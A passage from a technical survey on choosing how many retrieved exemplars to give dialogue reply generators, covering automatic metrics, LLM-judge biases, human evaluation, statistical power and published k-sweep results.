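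Like α-blending, the paraphrase puts the right answer in the prompt, but it comes with an input that the model can compare with the current one. The model can learn to copy only when the two inputs match. In *Recipes* and AARGH, the generator saw the old reply without its context, so it had much less information for deciding when to copy. For dialogue, this is another reason to keep each exemplar's context next to its reply, and it suggests training on prompts where only one of several exemplars is relevant. Conversation is harder than translation, however, because two people can say the same thing and need different replies. Malu and colleagues note that what counts as a similar example is less clear in multi-turn dialogue.

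## Measuring reply quality and copying

A developer who changes the number of exemplars needs to know whether the replies improved and whether the generator used the exemplars or just copied them. A program can score thousands of replies in seconds, but every automatic score misses something that matters in conversation.

### Reference overlap and exemplar overlap

BLEU began as a score for machine translation. It counts how many words and short word sequences in the generated reply $\hat r$ also occur in the reference reply $r$. For sequences of $n$ words, the precision is

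$$P_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(h(g, r),\, h(g, \hat r))}{\sum_g h(g, \hat r)}$$

where $h(g, r)$ is the number of times the sequence $g$ occurs in $r$. BLEU-N combines the precisions for lengths 1 to N and applies a penalty $b$ to replies that are shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU-N} = b\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln P_n\right), \qquad b = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - |r|/|\hat r|}\right)$$

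ROUGE-L, which comes from work on summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that both replies contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has $L$ words, precision is $L/|\hat r|$, recall is $L/|r|$, and the score is their F1.

In the running example, the reference reply to "what is a dm" was "lightdm, gdm, kdm, xdm, slim, etc." and the exemplar was "e.g. gdm, kdm, xdm". Suppose the generator repeats the exemplar word for word. Three of its four words and two of its three word pairs appear in the reference reply. The generated reply has four words and the reference has six, so $b$ is 0.61, and BLEU-2 is $0.61 \times \sqrt{0.75 \times 0.67} = 0.43$. The exemplar overlap is the same score computed against the exemplar instead of the reference reply, and here it is 1.00. The table adds three invented replies.

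| Generated reply | Reference overlap (BLEU-2) | Reference overlap (ROUGE-L) | Exemplar overlap (BLEU-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the program that shows your login screen, such as lightdm | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| e.g. gdm, kdm, xdm | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| try lightdm, gdm, kdm or xdm | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The definition in the second row gets the same BLEU-2 as "i don't know". A system that switched from the second reply to the third would gain 0.43 in reference overlap just by copying. The third and fourth replies have similar reference overlap, and only the exemplar overlap shows that the third copies while the fourth adapts. It also helps to check where the matching words came from. The fourth reply shares four words with the reference, but three of them are in the exemplar, so the generator supplied only "lightdm".

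A reply's overlap with its closest exemplar is a natural measure of copying, but it rises with k even if the generator ignores its exemplars, because ten old replies offer more chances of an accidental match than one. A fairer method is to compare every reply, including those written with no exemplars, with the same ten retrieved replies.

### Similarity, variety and perplexity

Embedding similarity can be high when two replies use different words with related meanings. The simplest version averages the word vectors in each reply and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It mostly detects whether two replies are about the same thing. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) includes a Twitter exchange that begins with someone saying they have never felt so sad. The candidate reply included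 "i'm just so happy for you". People rated it poorly, but its embedding scores were high, probably because "happy" has a vector close to that of "welcome" in the reference reply.

The result can also depend on how the score combines the word vectors. On the Ubuntu chats, Pandey and colleagues found that their exemplar system beat HRED, which has no exemplars, when they averaged the vectors (0.553 against 0.513), but lost when they kept only the most extreme value in each dimension (0.313 against 0.326).

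Distinct-n measures variety as the number of different n-word sequences in all of a system's replies, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. A system that answers "i don't know" to 100 contexts uses three different words out of 300, so its Distinct-1 is 1%. The score doesn't depend on the contexts, so varied nonsense scores well. Copying old replies also raises the score, because many different people wrote them. Longer output lowers it, because common words recur. A comparison between values of k should therefore use the same number of words from each.

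For a reference reply of $M$ words and a context $c$, the formula for perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln p(w_i \mid c, w_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity does not depend on the reply the model generates. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared two versions of the 2.7-billion-weight chatbot from *Recipes* that differed only in whether replies had to be at least 20 tokens long. Both versions have the same weights and therefore the same perplexity, but people preferred the conversations with longer replies 77% of the time. Perplexity is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a generator can use an exemplar at all, which the CORGE study used it to test. Computing it requires the model's word probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services do not provide.

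### How well overlap matches human judgement

Liu and colleagues tested whether these scores match human judgments. They took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu chats and collected five replies to each: a random utterance, one written by a person, two from retrieval systems, and one from a generator. Twenty-five computer science volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the rest.

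They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The median was about 0.55, which indicates moderate agreement. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and the average human rating, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

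| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. With only 100 replies, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2, but even that would be too weak for judging individual replies. The test should have been easy, since it included random replies alongside human ones.

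Some of the Twitter correlation came from words that carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the", the BLEU-2 correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Length also affected BLEU-1, which averaged 0.17 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.10 for the others, although people rated the two groups almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

These replies came from 2016 systems. Today's models write few obviously bad replies, which probably makes quality harder to measure with these scores. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better when replies are more constrained, such as those from call-centre agents who use standard sentences, but did not test this.

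### Language models as judges

Many researchers now have a language model rate replies or pick the better of two. On average, these judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,125 pairs of replies. They agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, and the humans agreed among themselves 79.5% of the time. (Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in the test.)

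On pairs where people had no clear favourite, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%. When the two disagreed, the models tended to choose warm replies that would fit almost any conversation, such as "That sounds really tough." This tendency is a particular problem for testing exemplars, whose main benefit is supposed to be more specific replies.

Judges are also worse at finding particular faults than at giving an overall verdict. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had language professionals mark the faults in 600 chatbot conversations in six languages, then gave the same task to models including GPT-5. The models nearly matched people at recognising conversations without faults, but even the best had an F1 below 0.4 (out of 1) for replies that lacked empathy or common sense. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o's scores matched those of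 three trained raters most closely on empathy and respectful tone. Scoring how warm a conversation sounds may be easier than noticing where empathy was missing.

A judge can have high overall agreement with people and still struggle with close calls. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on general chatbot answers and found that a judge with 85% agreement with people had a kappa of only about 0.48. If people chose each of two answers equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so chance agreement alone doesn't explain the drop. Kappa is probably lower because it includes pairs that people called ties, while the 85% leaves them out. This matters when choosing how many exemplars to retrieve, because replies written with three and five will often be nearly tied.

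When two texts are close in quality, their order can decide the judge's verdict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges pairs of news summaries in both orders. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion before deciding cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Repeating a test in the same order does not reveal this bias. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave almost the same verdicts every time but strongly favored one position.

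The standard precaution against order bias is to judge every pair of replies in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if both verdicts agree, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends recording disagreements as ties or sending them to a person.

The evidence on whether judges favour longer text is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' test, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and 57% once all summaries had to keep to a fixed length. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the strongest of its fifteen judges were close to neutral, while weaker ones favoured answers that looked more thorough. This bias can occur without padding, and the judges marked down obvious padding.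 Exemplars often change the length of replies, so a test should report the average length at each k.

Models may also favour their own writing when judging. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* argues that this bias cancels out when the same model writes both candidates, as it does when only k changes. It may not cancel fully, though. Earlier work described in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that the bias may be part of a wider preference for text that the judge finds predictable. Exemplars pull replies away from the model's usual style, and a terse "e.g. gdm, kdm, xdm" is less typical of a chatbot than a tidy paragraph, so the judge could favour the version without exemplars. A second judge from another company is only a partial check, because chatbots from different companies often write alike.

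Optimising for a judge's score can make the score meaningless. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to write the next turn of everyday conversations, with rewards from a judge that compared its reply with the real one. The judge's scores rose throughout training. People preferred the model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time before training and never afterwards, because the replies had become wordy and overeager. Choosing among five values of k optimises for the score far less than this training did. Rewriting a prompt fifty times to raise the score optimises for it more than choosing k does, so people should check the replies from the final version.

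### Asking people

Raters can score one system at a time or choose between two. Choosing is usually easier because raters do not have to keep a consistent idea of what a score of 4 means. Smith and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available. If a team rates k = 1 on Monday and k = 5 on Thursday, it may mistake a change of raters for an effect of k.

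Smith and colleagues tried several evaluation methods on three pairs of chatbots. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the chatbot they expected to be better. For methods that rate one chatbot at a time, they calculated this share from the scores.

| Method | Longer replies against shorter | Large model against small | Trained on dialogue against not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
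| Choose between two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Rate one system at every turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one system at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No evaluation method was best for every pair of systems. Choosing between replies at every turn worked best when one system often gave replies that made little sense in context. Badly matched exemplars also lead to such replies, so this method is a good first choice for evaluating replies generated from exemplars. It is less suited to finding contradictions between turns, such as when a chatbot borrows one speaker's job and another's children, because raters need to read whole conversations to find them.

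The question raters answer also matters. Smith and colleagues asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which suits casual chat. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), experts chose which conversation would make them more likely to come back to the system, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.83 on 400 pairs. For a help desk, a better approach is to ask whether the reply would solve the problem and, separately, whether it states anything untrue about this user. Raters should see the context but not the exemplars or the value of k. A second group can then check the replies against the exemplars for details that belong to someone else.

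Raters should be able to call a tie, and researchers should report how often they do. Suppose k = 5 beats k = 3 in 55% of untied comparisons, but raters call 60% of all pairs ties. Then k = 5 gives the better reply in 22% of all pairs and the worse one in 18%, which may not justify retrieving two more exemplars.

### How many comparisons a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If people truly prefer one system in a share $p$ of untied comparisons, the number needed to distinguish this from an even split is approximately

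$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1 - p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power.

| True win rate | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the 65% case as its example, in which 100 people give a power of over 80% but 25 give only about 30%. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, the median human evaluation covers 100 texts. With 100 untied comparisons, a true win rate of 55% has only about a 15% chance of producing a significant result. To reach significance, the observed win rate must be about 60% or more, which exaggerates the difference. A study of this size therefore cannot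 distinguish k = 3 from k = 5 unless the gap is large.

The 780 comparisons also need to be independent. Three people who judge the same pair of replies will often agree for the same reason. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the three provide only as much information as 1.5 independent judgements, so using new contexts is more efficient than adding raters. If raters call half the pairs ties, the test needs about 1,560 pairs. This is still affordable. Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324 choices between whole conversations in about six hours of paid work, and at that rate 780 would take under 15 hours.

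Comparing every value of k with every other requires many more human judgments. Five values make ten pairs, or 7,800 untied comparisons. Even if no values differed, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of finding at least one difference. To reduce the number of human judgments, researchers can narrow the choice with automatic scores and a model judge, then have people compare the chosen k with one alternative.

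### Running a fair k sweep

The first step is to divide the data by conversation. If a developer divides it by context-reply pair instead, one pair from a conversation can end up in the test set and a later pair in the store. The later pair's context will then contain the test pair's reference reply word for word. Pandey and colleagues avoided this in their technical support chats by setting aside 5,000 whole conversations for validation and another 5,000 for testing.

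The store must also exclude duplicates of test conversations. Liu and colleagues removed only one copy of each true reply, so the same reply remained available if it occurred elsewhere. This is reasonable for "thanks", which a live system would also find, but not for a question that someone posted twice with the same answer. A larger k is more likely to bring such a leaked answer into the prompt, so quality appears to rise with k. Limiting the store to conversations older than the test set prevents most of these leaks and also matches live use.

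A sweep over k needs a run with no exemplars (k = 0) and, for each other value of k, a run with the same number of random exemplars. Comparing k = 0 with random exemplars shows how giving the generator old replies affects its output, for example in tone and length. Comparing random with retrieved exemplars shows what the search adds. Without the random runs, a developer could credit the retriever with an improvement that random replies would have produced too. Scoring the top retrieved reply on its own also shows whether the generator improves on it.

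Only k, the number of exemplars, should change between runs. The model version, the instructions and the decoding settings that control how the model picks each word should stay fixed, except that the instructions shouldn't mention past replies at k = 0. The exemplars used at k = 5 should include the three used at k = 3, and the closest one should have the same position each time. If long exemplars have to fit a limit, the developer should cut them to the same length at every k, because otherwise the run with ten exemplars will also have the shortest ones.

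A generator trained with exemplars needs retraining for each k. A model trained with only one exemplar may do badly with five because the input is unfamiliar, even if five would have helped with suitable training. Two training runs with the same k can also differ by chance, so each k needs several runs. The results should separately report the number of exemplars used in training and the number used to generate replies.

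The developer should also record the cost and delay for each k. Ten replies of about 100 tokens each add 1,000 tokens to every prompt. That costs a quarter of a cent per message at $2.50 per million input tokens, the April 2026 price that Norman and colleagues list for GPT-5.4. Ten full support cases would add about seven cents at the RAFT test's average of 2,767 tokens each. The delay for the slowest 5% of replies matters as well as the median delay, especially in voice systems. *HEART* treats half a second before the model's first token as a practical limit for spoken conversation.

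The developer should choose k on the validation conversations and report its score on the test conversations. Suppose five values of k are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of about two points. The highest of the five scores will overstate its true value by about 2.3 points on average. Scoring the chosen k on new conversations removes this bias. If several values score too closely to tell apart, the smallest is the sensible choice because it takes less computation and gives the generator less text to copy.

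## What happens to quality as k changes

Only a few dialogue experiments vary k. In most of them, the first few exemplars bring nearly all of the improvement. Some scores fall as more are added, though it is often unclear whether the fall is real. All of these experiments compare values of k using automatic scores, and none had people compare replies from the same system at different values of k.

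### Generators trained with exemplars

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of different values of k, in *Pan More Gold from the Sand*. They trained two small generators, GPT-2 and T5, on 100,000 Reddit conversations and, separately, on 100,000 conversations about films. The retriever takes exemplars from the same training data, and these are replies without the conversations that preceded them. GPT-2 reads the exemplars and the context as a single text. T5 uses Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes the context with each exemplar separately, then draws on all the results at once as it writes.

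Choudhary and Kawahara (2022), in *Grounding in social media*, built a store of 600,000 Reddit thread titles, each with a comment. Their retriever matches the user's message to the titles and passes the accompanying comments to the generator, a BART model with 406 million weights. A title thus serves as the past context and its comment as the reply.

*Dynamic Demonstration Retrieval and Cognitive Understanding for Emotional Support Conversation* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduces D²RCU, the emotional-support system that did worse than PRCCF in a human evaluation. D²RCU searches with the client's latest message and a short description of the client, and retrieves pairs of past messages and supporters' replies. Its generator is a small version of the chatbot from *Recipes*.

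The table shows reference overlap at each k. The three studies used different versions of BLEU, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and generator | Conversations | Values of k | BLEU at each k | Values of k that people rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 | Reddit | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 3.4, 4.7, 4.9, 5.1, 5.4, 5.4 | 0 and 8 |
| Wang and colleagues, T5 | Reddit | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 3.7, 6.9, 7.2, 7.6, 7.8, 7.9 | 0 and 8 |
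| Choudhary and Kawahara, BART | Everyday talk, film scripts, Reddit | 0, 3, 5, 7 | 1.31, 9.78, 10.51, 10.48 | 0 and 5 |
| Xu and colleagues, small chatbot | Emotional support (ESConv) | 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 | 8.17, 7.83, 9.01, 7.86, 8.00 | 3 |

None of the three measured exemplar overlap at any k.

The first exemplar accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain in BLEU for T5 on Reddit. It accounted for about two-thirds for GPT-2 on Reddit and for both generators on the film conversations. Neither BLEU nor perplexity got worse as k grew to 16.

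Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues discard exemplars with very low matching scores, so 16 is a maximum. A context with only four good matches gets four exemplars even when k is 16. Large k may also benefit from overlap between the training and test data. Reddit threads branch, and the researchers sampled both sets at random and don't mention keeping each thread within one set. The store may therefore contain replies from a test conversation's own thread, and a larger k is more likely to retrieve them.

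People rated T5's replies 3.1 out of 5 for relevance without exemplars and 3.5 with eight. Fluency rose from 3.1 to 3.6. These ratings are good evidence that the exemplars helped, but they can't show whether eight helped more than one.

A larger store mattered more to T5 than a larger k. With a word-based search and k fixed at 8, adding 600,000 pairs to the store raised its BLEU on Reddit from 6.9 to 9.0. Going from 8 exemplars to 16 added 0.1. (GPT-2 gained only 0.1 from the larger store, so this depends on the generator.)

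Choudhary and Kawahara call k = 5 the "sweet spot", but it beats k = 7 by only 0.03 BLEU, far too little to mean anything. When they replaced the Reddit comments with Wikipedia passages, the scores again levelled off at five. The share of distinct word pairs, which measures the variety of the replies, jumped from 16.9% at k = 3 to 26.6% at k = 5 and stayed there at k = 7. Retrieving two more comments seems unlikely to cause that jump by itself. Shorter replies at k = 5 and 7 would also raise the share, but the researchers don't report reply lengths.

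D²RCU is the only one of these systems with a clear peak, at three exemplars. Xu and colleagues say that one exemplar gives the system too little to go on, while five or ten bring in irrelevant material. Their scores fit this explanation poorly. Ten exemplars should bring in more irrelevant material than five, but they scored slightly better on both BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L. The version with no exemplars also beat those with one, five and ten on both measures, so taken literally, exemplars helped only when there were three.

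Chance differences between training runs could produce this pattern, and Xu and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The scores at k = 3 match the system's main test results, so they seem to have compared the values of k on the test conversations, which makes the best value look better than it is. They also cut the exemplars off at 512 tokens in total. If each pair takes about 100 tokens, five pairs reach the limit, and raising k to ten adds almost nothing. PRCCF, which uses the same conversations and the same limit, did best with five.

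### Prompted chatbots

Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, put zero, one or five complete conversations into the prompts of three OpenAI models. They picked the conversations at random from EmpatheticDialogues, so the results apply to examples in general, not to retrieved ones. The table gives the BLEU-2 scores.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
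|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.88 | 6.71 | 8.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.51 | 5.62 | 9.37 |
| ChatGPT | 6.19 | 6.79 | 7.85 |

GPT-3.5 did worse with one random example than with none, so testing only those two settings would have suggested that examples hurt. One random conversation is a poor sample of how listeners reply, and the model may have copied its peculiarities.

The same study gives a strong reason not to choose k by BLEU. When Qian and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few conversations similar to the current one, BLEU-2 rose from 6.19 to 7.07, but people saw little difference in empathy. They found the replies with similar exemplars more empathetic in 26.3% of cases and the original ChatGPT's in 25.3%, and called the rest ties. Another version used no exemplars and had ChatGPT infer the user's feelings and situation before replying. Its BLEU-2 was only 4.99, yet people preferred it for empathy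 by 59.3% to 17.3%.

Fu, Inoue and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning before Responding*, did retrieve their exemplars. They gave ChatGPT the two to six most similar past conversations, each with notes on what the speaker wanted and how the listener felt. Trained classifiers then scored the replies from 0 to 2 on exploration and emotional reaction. Exploration means showing interest in the other person's situation, usually by asking about it, and emotional reaction means expressing a feeling. The last row gives the scores for human-written replies.

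| k | Emotion accuracy | Exploration | Emotional reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| Human replies | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The peak in emotion accuracy at k = 4 could easily be due to chance, since the test used at most 500 contexts. The fall in exploration is much larger, and it made the replies less like human ones. Emotional reaction also fell, but that made the replies more like human ones, so the lower score may be an improvement.

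It isn't clear why more exemplars led to fewer questions. The people in the exemplars asked a lot of questions, so simple imitation should have had the opposite effect. Before each reply, ChatGPT also wrote down how it would react as the listener. As k rose, these notes increasingly matched the ones inferred from the real reply (F1 went from 19.3 to 29.5), even though the replies became less like human ones in how often they asked questions.

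Fu and colleagues also ran human tests at k = 2 and k = 4. Each test compared replies written with and without the extra notes, so the results don't show whether people prefer two exemplars or four.

### Steering one property of a reply

The most recent sweep with example conversations, *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026), is narrower and tests how well a model controls the difficulty of its replies. A Gemini model played an English tutor and had to write each reply at a requested difficulty, on a six-level scale from beginner to advanced. The researchers wrote 20 conversations by hand, kept ten as examples and tested on the other ten, with 2,520 replies for each setting. The error is the squared distance, in levels, between the requested difficulty and the difficulty that another model measured.

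With ordinary prompting, the average error was 1.621 without examples, fell to a low of 0.659 with eight example conversations, and was 0.70 with 100. These correspond to typical misses of about 1.3, 0.8 and 0.8 levels. The 95% ranges for 8 and 100 examples overlap (±0.020 and ±0.044), so the small rise could be due to chance. The 100 examples also came from only ten conversations, cut off at different turns, so they added little new information.

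This measures control over one attribute of a reply, and a reply at the right level can still be dull or miss the student's point. Kogan and colleagues also chose their examples at random, so later examples were no less similar to the test conversation than earlier ones.

Their own technique, Retcon, gets more out of each example conversation by inserting an instruction with the measured difficulty before its turns. It does the same for the conversation in progress. With no example conversations, this cut the error to 0.821, a reduction more than four-fifths as large as the one from eight ordinary examples. Retcon's lowest error, 0.544, came with four example conversations. How much an example helps evidently depends on how the developer labels it, so the best k for one prompt format may be wrong for another.

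### The curve in other tasks

Many more sweeps of k exist for other tasks, and they help show how quality changes with k, but not which k is best for dialogue. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) concludes that more examples generally help language models, though each added example helps less, and that text generation tasks benefit more than classification.

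Three studies on understanding conversations had different results. In *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025), a model's record of what the user had asked for kept improving up to ten examples. *In-Context Examples Matter* tested one to six examples for recognising emotions and found a moderate number sufficient. In *Reasoning in Conversation* (2024), where most tasks had two or three possible labels, three examples worked best and four slightly worse. It recommends one example per label, which doesn't apply to free replies because they have no labels.

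In *Refract ICL*, Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) went much further, testing up to 2,000 examples on three Google models that could accept about 8,000, 32,000 and 2 million tokens at once. The table shows their results for English-to-Japanese translation, the nearest of their tasks to writing a reply. Each figure is the change in BLEU (scored from 0 to 1) compared with using no examples. "Similar" examples come from a word-based search, and a dash means the examples did not fit.

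| Model and examples | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 2 (8,000 tokens), random | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.05 | – |
| Flan-PaLM 2, similar | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.01 | – |
| Gemini (32,000 tokens), random | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Gemini, similar | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
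| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2 million tokens), random | +0.15 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, similar | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.38 |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, one similar example worked almost as well as 100 random ones. Increasing the number of random examples to 2,000 helped on some tasks but not others. On the two tasks where Akula and colleagues compared the methods at that scale, carefully selected examples still worked better than random ones.

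In smaller sweeps, quality often levels off or peaks early. *BanglaForge* (Dihan, Ahmed and Rahman, 2025) uses language models to write programs from descriptions in Bangla. Going from three hand-picked examples to five raised the share of problems solved from 60.25% to 61.25% with one model and from 60.0% to 62.5% with another, gains of four and ten problems out of 400. *SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the task of deciding whether one event in a text caused another. Raising the number of examples from two to six lowered F1 on all three datasets, in one case from 49.9 to 47.1. On another dataset, four examples worked best.

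Quality does not always peak at a small k. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) is about writing the wrong options for multiple-choice questions, a task that, like dialogue, has many acceptable answers. When examples were chosen for similarity, the match with human-written options improved on all six datasets as k rose from 5 to 30, in one case from 24.4 to 26.1.

### Why the gains shrink and sometimes reverse

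A simple model explains most of these curves. Suppose a good reply needs one particular detail, such as the name of a program, and exemplar $i$ contains it with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Exemplar $i$ helps only if no earlier exemplar has already supplied the detail, so its expected gain is

$$g_i = p_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - p_j)$$

The retriever puts the best matches first, so $p_i$ decreases down the list. With invented probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the gains are 0.40, 0.15, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02. The first exemplar accounts for well over half the total gain, as it did for T5. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) reports a similar curve for comments on program changes. Exact matches with the human comment rose from 1.39% without exemplars to 2.90% with eight, and the first exemplar accounted for 1.17 of the 1.51 percentage points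 gained.

In this model, quality can level off as k grows but can't fall, because exemplars can't do harm. If each exemplar can also spoil the reply with probability $h$, adding exemplars helps only while $g_i$ is larger than $h$. In this example, the best k is three when $h$ is 0.05 and at least five when $h$ is 0.01.

The most obvious way a larger k can hurt quality is by adding exemplars that fit the context less well. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of poor matches by giving their generators random replies. With T5 on Reddit, BLEU was 3.6, against 3.7 with no exemplars, so irrelevant replies did almost no damage. But when they used retrieved replies, removing the filter for weak matches lowered BLEU from 7.8 to 7.2. A likely explanation is that a generator trained with random replies learns to ignore them all, while one trained with mostly useful replies learns to rely on them,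 so a bad one can make its output worse. A prompted model may also be vulnerable to bad replies, since it is instructed to use the past replies as a guide.

*Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026) describes what may be the same effect. ChatGPT usually wrote better highlights with more examples, but on one dataset it did best with a single example. The paper's suggested explanation is that the examples in that dataset differed a lot from the test papers, so adding more made the highlights worse.

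Length is a separate cause of lower quality, as the translation table shows. Flan-PaLM 2 went from a gain of 0.04 with ten random examples to a loss of 0.05 with fifty, when its window was close to full. Random examples don't become less similar as k grows, so poor similarity can't be the cause. Gemini 1.5 Pro had plenty of room in its window and lost nothing between ten and a hundred similar examples, although the later ones must have been less similar.

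Hao and colleagues attribute the drop in quality at k = 6 to both longer prompts and less relevant examples. The less relevant examples are the more likely cause, because six short passages take up little of the context window of GPT-4o-mini, the model they used. Ten short support replies would also take up little of a current model's window, so less relevant examples would again be the more likely cause of a drop in quality.

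Repeating examples seems to waste space more than it does harm. Akula and colleagues repeated the examples that were difficult for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scores rose slightly on five of eleven tasks and fell on none. Those tasks don't include conversation, where retrieving five replies that all ask some version of "what happened?" might well lead the generator to ask it again after the user has already answered.

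Conflict between exemplars is probably the most serious cause for a help desk, and none of the dialogue sweeps examined it. Two users can describe the same error and receive opposite advice because their computers differ. At Purdue, the model given five past resolutions mixed in steps from tickets that didn't apply. A direct test would compare five exemplars with the same fix to five with different fixes, keeping length and similarity constant.

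### Does a larger k spread the copying?

No dialogue sweep reports exemplar overlap at more than one k, so none shows whether a generator relies less on each exemplar when it has more of them. The effect should depend on the fusion method. When a system averages the exemplars' vectors, as LEMPEx does, each one's influence shrinks to 1/k. A language model with ten replies in its prompt can still copy any one of them in full, and a larger k gives it more replies to copy from.

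A larger k also shouldn't dilute the influence of any single comment in Choudhary and Kawahara's system. It works like RAG-Sequence, so a reply that closely follows one comment can still be chosen. They found that some replies depended too much on the stored comments. For example, when someone said "Oh god you scared me!", the chatbot answered "Ahahah! We need a fitness instructor."

Variety rises with k in several of these studies, but copying also raises the variety score, so the rise doesn't show how copying changes with k either. Measuring exemplar overlap against the same set of retrieved replies at every k would show this.

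### Do stronger models need fewer exemplars?

*Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that better models work best with fewer retrieved examples. In writing code for blockchain contracts, the newer Qwen2.5 did best with two examples and the older CodeLlama with three. The proposed reason is that a better model can pick up the pattern from fewer examples. But a difference of one example between two models is weak evidence.

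Other results show the opposite. In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023), the weaker open models stopped improving or got much worse after two to four examples, while OpenAI's models could benefit from more. The Google models that could read longer prompts also kept improving with more examples.

Both can be true, because a stronger model lowers both $g_i$ and $h$. An exemplar is less likely to add information the model lacks, and the model is better at ignoring an exemplar that doesn't apply. Suppose the stronger model supplies the missing detail by itself half the time, which halves every gain in the invented example, and its risk of being misled falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The third exemplar's gain is then 0.034, which is above the risk, and the fourth's is 0.019, which is just below it, so the best k is still three.

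A current model may need no exemplars for questions of general knowledge. But it starts with no more information than an older model about a particular organisation's procedures, and it is less easily misled by irrelevant text, which is a reason to retrieve more exemplars. None of the dialogue experiments that measured reply quality at different values of k used a model newer than the 2023 ChatGPT, so a developer can't use their results to set k for a current model.

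### Choosing k

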